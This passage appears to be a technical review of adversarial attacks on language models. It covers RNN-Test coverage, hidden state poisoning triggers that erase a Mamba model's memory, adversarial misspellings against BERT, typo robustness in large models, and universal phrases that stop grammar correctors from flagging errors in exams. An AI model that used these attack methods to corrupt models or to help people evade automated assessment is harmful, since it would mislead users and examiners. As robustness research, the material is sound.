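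Guo and colleagues looked for a relation between coverage and performance on their language model, spelling corrector and speech recogniser. They found correlations that were weakly positive or even negative, and concluded that higher coverage does not reliably mean a more effective attack. Their evidence is thin, because they do not print the correlations, and the coverage of the various methods mostly differed by less than five percentage points, which makes any relation hard to see. Still, the opposite result would have favoured their own tool, and other researchers had similar doubts. They cite a 2019 paper on image networks by Dong and colleagues, with a title that reports a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

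They also answer a different criticism, by Li and colleagues, that coverage adds little because it leads to much the same changes as an ordinary attack. In a two-dimensional plot of the changes that different objectives made to one input, the points lay far apart. This suggests that coverage finds different changes, but it doesn't show that they are useful, and on DeepSpeech the changes from coverage alone were nearly harmless.

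Huang and colleagues reject the premise that a coverage measure must correlate strongly with adversarial inputs, because they see its purpose as making tests diverse. Similarly, high coverage of ordinary software lowers the chance that a whole region of the program has gone untested, but doesn't prove that the test suite finds many bugs.

Some of their results fit this view. When they made 5,000 test images from examples of a single digit, their measure based on the forget gate reached 10%. With examples of all ten digits, it reached 95%. Neuron coverage was already 93% with one digit, so it would not have revealed the difference. Directing the search at uncovered conditions raised two of their three measures to 100%. The number of adversarial images rose only from 226 to 244, but they came from 32 different originals instead of 18.

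DeepStellar's 87,596 adversarial images all came from 100 originals, and many may be near copies that expose the same fault.

The two sides partly have different uses of coverage in mind. Coverage can help show which behaviour a test set has missed, even if it predicts attack success poorly. An attack on a speech recogniser needs an objective that leads to bad transcripts, and the evidence that coverage does this is weak. Both uses still need a success criterion, because someone has to judge the output to decide whether a newly visited state has produced an error.

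### Newer recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have returned in new forms, because a transformer's cost grows quickly with the length of the text. The best-known new design is Mamba, a state space model. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, attack its memory directly. In simplified form, its hidden state follows

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t ,$$

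where both $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t$ depend on the current token. The factor $\bar A_t$ plays the part of an LSTM's forget gate. If an attacker finds tokens for which it is small, a few of them erase what came before. With factors of at most 0.3, for example, six tokens leave no more than $0.3^6$, or 0.07%, of the old state.

Like RNN-Test, the search for such tokens uses an objective that ignores the output. Le Mercier and colleagues compare the state after a text followed by the trigger with the state after the trigger alone. If the two vectors point the same way, the text has had almost no effect on the final state. They built triggers of six tokens, choosing each from 1,000 random candidates, and the best one gave a cosine of 0.997 between the two states in the first layer.

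To measure the damage, they gave the model the abstract of a scientific paper, a trigger, six other abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first one. The trigger doesn't alter that abstract, so the correct answers stay the same. Seven triggers written by hand in the style of prompt injections cut the average score by 62%, and five of them had a statistically significant effect. The score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. Mamba started at only 0.24, so its accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%.

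Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether the model might have been following an instruction to forget. They compared two triggers, both worded as if the task were already finished. The one stating that the text had been deleted lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and the one stating that the text had been kept permanently still lowered it by 5.4 points. The form of the trigger evidently mattered more than the request to forget.

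SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, answered almost perfectly with and without the triggers. Unlike Mamba, it had been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of that size trained to follow instructions. Jamba, a much larger model that combines Mamba layers with attention, also withstood the handwritten triggers in this test.

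In the attack on Mamba, as in RNN-Test, disturbing the hidden state more did not reliably damage the output more. An evolutionary search found triggers that erased the first layer's state even more completely than the handwritten ones, but most of them damaged the answers less. The size of the output from a layer in the middle of the network predicted the damage much better, and its correlation with the score across triggers was −0.97. When the search targeted that layer instead, it found a meaningless string that lowered the score to 0.117. An internal objective can therefore work well, but to find the right one, Le Mercier and colleagues first had to measure which internal change went with wrong answers.

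Their true-or-false questions avoid the problem of scoring free text, and they say they did not measure the effect on open-ended generation. They describe earlier robustness work on state space models as dealing with classification or with harmless changes to the input.

Even less is known about RWKV, a recurrent design that trains in parallel like a transformer. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) describes its behaviour under attack as not yet well understood, and *The Evolution of RWKV* (2024) lists its robustness compared with transformers as an open question. Studies that attack Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM) and score whole transcripts or translations are hard to find. RNN-Test's results on 20 clips therefore may not hold for the recurrent networks people build now.

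## Language modelling and spelling correction

Guo and colleagues also tried RNN-Test on a language model and a spelling corrector, changing one word or character of the input each time. In both tasks, such an edit can change the correct output. Replacing a word can affect which words should come next, and adding a typing error can make it unclear what the writer meant.

### The two parts of a rise in perplexity

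The surprise of a word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. For a text of $T$ words,

$$\text{PP}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty per word equals that of a choice among ten equally likely words.

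Suppose a model gives the words of "turn off the kitchen light" the probabilities 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.2. Their product is 1/100,000, so the perplexity is 10. If an attacker replaces "kitchen" with "orchestra", the new word is a thousand times less probable than "kitchen" (0.00002), and "light" becomes ten times less probable after it (0.02), so the perplexity rises to 63.

If $s$ is a word's surprise in the original text and $s'$ its surprise in the altered one, replacing word $k$ changes the total surprise by

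$$\big[s'(w'_k)-s(w_k)\big]+\sum_{t>k}\big[s'(w_t)-s(w_t)\big].$$

The first part is how much more surprising the new word is than the old one. The second is the change in surprise of the words after it. The surprise of earlier words doesn't change, because the model reads from left to right. In the example the two parts are 6.9 and 2.3, so three quarters of the rise comes from "orchestra".

A good model should show that part of the rise, because "Turn off the orchestra light" is an odd thing to write and a model that expected it would be a worse model of English. A useless model that gave each of 10,000 words the same probability would be perfectly robust by this measure, because its perplexity would be 10,000 before and after any attack.

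### RNN-Test on 25 newspaper sentences

Guo and colleagues trained an LSTM language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and attacked the first 25 sentences of its test set. The last column of the table gives the rise in log perplexity, which is the average surprise per word.

| Change to the sentences | Perplexity | Rise in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150.46 | – |
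| Random word | 229.97 | 0.42 |
| DLFuzz | 233.35 | 0.44 |
| Hidden-state coverage alone | 238.07 | 0.46 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 240.07 | 0.47 |
| RNN-Test with cell-state coverage | 277.44 | 0.61 |
| RNN-Test with hidden-state coverage | 285.13 | 0.64 |

Random replacement needs no knowledge of the model, yet it gives about two thirds of the rise from the best version of RNN-Test. The adapted classifier attacks barely improve on random replacement. The paper also lists a "generation rate" of 100% for RNN-Test, but this only counts the sentences that the tool changed, and random replacement reaches 100% too.

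The meaning of the remaining third depends on whether the attack altered only the model's input or also the text it had to predict. A language model reads each word and predicts the next, so a test program holds the sentence twice, once as input and once, shifted by one word, as the text to predict. The paper does not appear to specify whether the attack altered both copies or only the input.

If it altered both, the surprise of the new word counts. The Penn Treebank vocabulary has 10,000 words (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*). A word drawn at random from it has an average surprise of at least ln 10,000, or 9.2, however the model distributes its probabilities. The original words average ln 150.46, or 5.0, so the new word adds about 4.2 or more. The network handles ten words at a time, and averaged over those ten the increase is 0.42 per word, which is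 the entire effect of random replacement. Averaged over a sentence of average length, 21 words, the increase is about half that effect.

One of the paper's examples suggests the same thing. The original input, "no it was n't black Monday", has a perplexity of 260. RNN-Test replaces "Monday" with "$", and the perplexity rises to 514. If perplexity is computed over just these six words, the altered text is about 60 times less probable than the original. Any decent model of financial news should assign "black $" a probability at least 60 times lower than "black Monday". The fast gradient sign method replaces "Monday" with "co.", which makes the text only nine times less probable. On this reading, RNN-Test raised perplexity more because its replacement word was odder.

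If the attack altered only the input, the new word's surprisal is not counted, and the whole increase comes from the words after it. This seems more like damage, but the correct prediction has still changed. After a dollar sign, a good model gives high probability to a number, so surprisal should be high if the sentence ends there or continues as it did after "Monday".

Perplexity can also rise without visibly changing the model's output. When "co." replaced "Monday", perplexity rose by 45%, but the generated sample still began "economy goes forward on behalf of". With "$" instead, the sample began "soviets appear reluctant toward". Guo and colleagues call such results totally wrong in meaning, though the original sample wasn't a sensible continuation either.

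### Scoring an unchanged continuation

A fairer test would edit only the context, keep its meaning, and measure surprise on a continuation that stays the same. Let $x$ be the original context, $x'$ the edited one and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ the continuation. The damage is

$$D=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln\frac{p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}{p(y_j\mid x',\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}.$$

For instance, $x$ could be "turn off the kitchen light", $x'$ "turn off the kitchen lamp" and $y$ "before you go to bed". If the perplexity of $y$ rises from 20 to 40, $D$ is ln 2, or 0.69. For a good model, $D$ should be near zero, because the choice between "light" and "lamp" has little to do with going to bed. The test still needs a comparison with randomly chosen synonyms.

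Khandelwal and colleagues have already carried out half of this design. They disturbed the context of an LSTM language model and scored the unchanged next word, averaging over three trained models. Perplexity rose by about 65% when they deleted all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five words back, but by only 17% when they deleted as many words at random. They were measuring how much context the model uses and removed information on purpose, so the rise is not a fault in the model. An attack needs a control like their random deletions.

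Their results also help decide how long the continuation should be. Shuffling words more than 50 positions back had almost no effect. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports a similar result for transformers. After the first 256 tokens of a 512-token text had lost their order, predictions more than 50 tokens further on hardly changed. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), shuffling or replacing text more than 2,000 tokens away made very little difference to a transformer built for long documents. A long continuation would therefore dilute the damage from an edit, so it would be better to report $D$ separately for near and distant words.

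### Retraining on the altered sentences

Guo and colleagues then added 82.5 KB of adversarial inputs to the 5.1 MB of training text and trained the language model again. They report averages over five runs:

| Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.2 | 43.7 | +1.1% |
| Validation | 122.4 | 121.0 | −1.2% |
| Test | 117.5 | 102.8 | −12.6% |

They conclude that the added inputs reduce overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn its training text too specifically. The small rise on the training text and the small fall on the validation text fit this explanation, but the test result fits less well. The validation and test sets are both newspaper text that the model has not trained on, so a general improvement should help both about equally, yet the test set improved more than ten times as much as the validation set.

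One possibility is that test material leaked into the training data. The main evaluation attacked sentences from the test set, and each altered sentence differs from its original by a single word. The paper does not say which sentences were used to create the inputs for retraining.

Leakage from the 25 evaluated sentences alone can't explain the result. The training text has about 0.9 million words, so 82.5 KB is roughly 14,600 words. The 25 sentences contain only about 520 words, or 0.6% of the test set's 82,430. Even if the retrained model predicted every one of those words with certainty, test perplexity would fall by only about 3%.

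But the 14,600 words could also be one altered copy each of about 700 test sentences, or 18% of the test set. The perplexities of 43 and 118 mean that log perplexity is 1.0 lower on text the model has trained on. If 18% of the test set had this reduction, log perplexity over the whole set would fall by 0.18 and perplexity by about 16%, somewhat more than the reported fall.

This shows that leakage could be large enough, but not that it happened. One could test for it by making the added inputs from training sentences only and checking whether the test set still gains more than the validation set. A second run with randomly altered sentences would show whether the attack contributes anything.

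### When a misspelling is recoverable

A spelling corrector's output can be judged against the text the writer meant to type, which is a firmer standard than a language model has. An extra typing error doesn't change what the writer meant, but it can remove the evidence for it.

The classic way to correct spelling combines two probabilities. If $s$ is the string on the page and $w$ a word that the writer may have meant,

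$$P(w\mid s,\text{context})\ \propto\ P(s\mid w)\,P(w\mid\text{context}).$$

The first factor on the right is the chance of typing $s$ when one means $w$, and the second is how well $w$ fits the sentence. A misspelling is recoverable if one word is far more probable than all others.

"Turn off the kitchne light" is recoverable because "kitchen" is the only plausible correction. "Turn of the kitchen light" is recoverable too, although "of" is a real word, because only "off" makes sense there. "Turn ofn the kitchen light" can't be reliably recovered, because the writer may have typed "n" for the last letter of "off" or added an "f" to "on". If both slips are equally likely, and both requests are too, no corrector can be right more than half the time. Counting "on" as an error when an attack produces "ofn" therefore penalises the corrector for failing at a task that nobody could do reliably.

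A sound success criterion therefore has two conditions: most readers can still tell what the writer meant, and the corrector gets it wrong.

RNN-Test's best-known example meets both. Given the input "I would swim through theocean just to see your smile again", the corrector, an LSTM encoder-decoder, correctly outputs "the ocean". When RNN-Test changes "theocean" to "theoKcean", the corrector outputs "the cocean", though any reader would still see "the ocean" in the changed input. In another example, "The sound of yur voice islike siren's songto me", RNN-Test changes "islike" to "islte", and the output contains "istle". Most people would probably guess "is like" from the rest of the sentence, but "islte" on its own could as easily be "isle" or "is late".

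Guo and colleagues built 160 misspelt sentences for these tests. The table gives their results, with any worsening of the output counted as a success.

| Change to the sentences | Reported WER | BLEU | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 0.870 | – |
| Random character | 7.10 | 0.830 | 64.58% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 7.19 | 0.829 | 73.61% |
| RNN-Test with cell-state coverage | 7.49 | 0.822 | 76.39% |
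| Cell-state coverage alone | 8.00 | 0.823 | 77.78% |

As in the speech tests, the paper gives no unit for the WER, but the values make most sense as the average number of wrong characters per sentence. If so, a corrector that copies the attacker's character into its output adds 1 to the score. Random changes add 1.47 and RNN-Test adds 1.86, so random changes raise the score almost four fifths as much as RNN-Test does.

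The success rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 144 attempts, with 93 successes for random changes and 110 for RNN-Test. The difference of 17 is probably not due to chance, although that is less certain if the attempts include repeated runs on the same sentences. Coverage alone did slightly better than the full method, so the objective that pushes the states apart seems to have contributed nothing here, whereas it contributed most of the improvement on speech.

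Nobody checked which of the altered sentences people could still correct. The 64.58% for random characters and the figure for RNN-Test both include failures like "the cocean", which a person could correct, as well as cases in which the intended word was lost.

### Word recognition against chosen misspellings

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) restricted the attack to misspellings from which readers should be able to recover the original word. The attacker may swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, but only in words of at least four letters. The attacker can't change the first and last letters, or common words such as "the". These rules follow psychological studies in which people could read words with jumbled middles.

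The target was BERT, a pretrained transformer, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attack tried every allowed edit until one changed the label. A single edit per review cut accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. In a small check, people gave the original label to 48 of 50 attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones. This supports the claim that the edits preserved the correct label, but it doesn't show that people could recover every word, as a spelling corrector would need to.

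As a defence, Pruthi and colleagues put a recurrent word recogniser in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, so "kitchen" and "kicthen" have the same representation. An LSTM that processes the sentence in both directions then predicts the intended word. The recogniser needs a fallback for words outside its vocabulary, and the choice of fallback affected the results. In the table, WER is the recogniser's error rate on randomly misspelt words.

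| Treatment of unknown words | WER | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Write "a" instead | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The recogniser with the highest word error rate (WER) gave the best protection. Sensitivity explains this result. It is the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word, divided by the number of misspellings tried. An attacker needs only one output that fools the classifier, so each additional output improves the chance of success. WER on random misspellings measures how often the recogniser is wrong, but not how many different outputs its errors give an attacker.

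Replacing every unknown word with "a" works for reviews because their sentiment seldom depends on one word. It would work very badly for a system that must output text. Even when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, this fallback lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, partly because it replaced correctly spelt names.

Training the classifier on attacked reviews, the usual alternative, raised accuracy under a one-edit attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and the model did not generalise to misspellings of other words. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes training that builds the attack into one model's loss from training that prepares a general-purpose model with adversarial samples.

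### Errors that people really make

An attacker searches for the misspelling that most damages the model's output, whereas ordinary writers make errors without knowing anything about the model. Results for one kind of error may not hold for the other.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and from language learners' essays. They replaced words in transcripts of talks with these errors wherever they had one for the word, which was about 40% of the words in French and German. They also made artificial errors, for example by scrambling the letters in a word or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation with an LSTM system that builds its word vectors from characters.

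| Trained on | Clean test text | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard errors | 32.0 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

The system trained on clean text handled natural errors better than keyboard errors, but the keyboard errors affected every word, while the natural errors affected fewer than half. The comparison between training methods is more useful, and it shows that training on artificial errors hardly helped with natural ones. The artificial errors did not include phonetic errors, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", or missing letters, which made up 34% and 32% of a sample of about 40 natural German errors.

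The system may have scored high after training on natural errors because it had learned particular misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk used the same list of errors for training and testing, and they acknowledge that some replacements occur in both. The system also scored higher on misspelt text than on clean text.

Spell-checking the text before translation gave mixed results. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's BLEU from 38.7 to 18.6 for German, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker raised it to 25.0. For Czech, where the spell-checker must choose among many forms of a word, it lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. Evidently, many errors that a person can correct are hard to correct one word at a time.

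*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports more favourable results for training on artificial errors. A different mixture of them recovered half of the BLEU lost to natural errors in German and a fifth in Czech, but had no significant effect on MTNT, a test set of real Reddit comments.

#### Large language models

Large language models are trained on plenty of misspelt text and cope better with it, though not perfectly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors by replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys and swapping adjacent letters only if different hands type them. It alters long words more often than short ones. People judged an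 average of 10.0 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for random letter edits. The study had no sentences with real typing errors for comparison, so it is hard to tell how close 10.0 is to the score those would receive.

MulTypo never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a typo in a number could change the correct answer. A reader who sees "50 apples" cannot tell that the writer meant 500.

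With one error per ten words, the average score across all tasks fell by 3.7% for the largest Gemma model and 9.9% for the smallest. Scores fell most on mathematical word problems. With four errors per ten words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 42.7 on these problems when the errors came from MulTypo, 36.2 when they came from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0 when they were random letter edits. Random edits therefore exaggerate how much ordinary typing errors lower scores on this task.

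The translation scores were in a different order, at 31.4 with MulTypo, 30.2 with random edits and 28.1 with the Wikipedia errors. But the Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so part of the lower score may come from those changes in meaning rather than from a weakness in the model.

Keyboard errors also poorly represent the mistakes people make in languages they type by sound. A Chinese writer enters a pronunciation and picks from a list of characters, so a slip can produce a valid but wrong word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studies similar errors in Japanese and notes that most earlier work is on English.

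### Hiding errors from a grammar corrector

An attack on a grammar corrector can succeed by making it leave text unchanged. Some language tests use the number of corrections as a score, with fewer corrections indicating better writing. Raina, Lu and Gales (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, looked for a phrase that a candidate could add to every sentence to stop the system from correcting it. Candidates can't query the system during an exam, so the same phrase has to work for everyone. They counted the attack as successful on a sentence if the corrector made no edits to it.

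Against Gramformer, a transformer-based corrector, adding four words after a full stop raised the share of unedited sentences by almost 40% on one test set and more than doubled it on two others. The added phrase does not change the candidate's own sentence, so the errors in it still need the same corrections, a requirement that few attacks on text meet so well.

The share of unedited sentences is still a rough measure, because it includes sentences that had no errors. Recall, the share of the reference corrections that the system makes, is more direct. It fell from 43.7% to 30.7%, so the system corrected 30% fewer errors. Precision, the share of the system's corrections that match the reference, stayed at about 51%. The standard score for this task, F0.5, gives precision more weight, so it fell only from 49.8 to 45.2 and understates the attack's success if the goal is to hide mistakes.

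Raina and colleagues also used perplexity as a defence, flagging text whose perplexity under a language model was too high. This worked only moderately, because learners' sentences also tend to have high perplexity. When they searched for phrases that would pass this filter, the phrases worked better than the unfiltered ones. A filter can't improve the best possible phrase, so the original search, which chose one word at a time, must have missed better ones. A nine-word phrase made this way for Gramformer also raised the share of sentences that another corrector, Gector, left unedited from 44% to 50%. A phrase made for Gector itself raised it to 55%.

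In the companion paper *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, Raina and Gales (2022) replaced words instead of adding them. Changing "life" to "metamorphosis" alters the meaning but need not alter the grammatical errors, which are all that matter here. Swapping male for female pronouns reduced the average number of corrections by 7.2% on one test set, and the reverse swap raised it by 64.3%. Raina and Gales call this a worrying bias.

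These percentages come from small counts. The first swap affected 40 sentences and removed about six corrections. The second affected 110 sentences and added about 40 corrections, but it always replaced "her" with "his", which turns "I saw her" into the incorrect "I saw his". Some of the added corrections must therefore fix real errors.

*Beyond Hard Samples* (2023) defines an attack on a corrector as a similar input whose output differs from the original correct text. This definition is a problem when the attack changes a correct word, because the output should then contain the new word, and a right answer counts as a successful attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoGEC*, avoid this by making the same change in the input and the reference. They replace only phrases outside the errors and add error-free sentences before and after the text, so the required corrections stay valid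 by construction.

In one example, GPT-4 (2023) corrected "least" to "most" and "facilitate" to "facilitating" in a sentence about discovery learning, but missed the same errors in a longer passage on another subject. Training correctors on passages varied in this way raised F0.5 by 9.9 to 20.8 points on three test sets with added context. Language models wrote the added sentences for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the models' style.

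A grammar corrector's output can also be used to attack the metrics that score it. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, devised strategies that let a corrector get undeservedly high scores from four automatic metrics that use no reference text. These metrics agree well with human judges on the output of systems not designed to exploit them.
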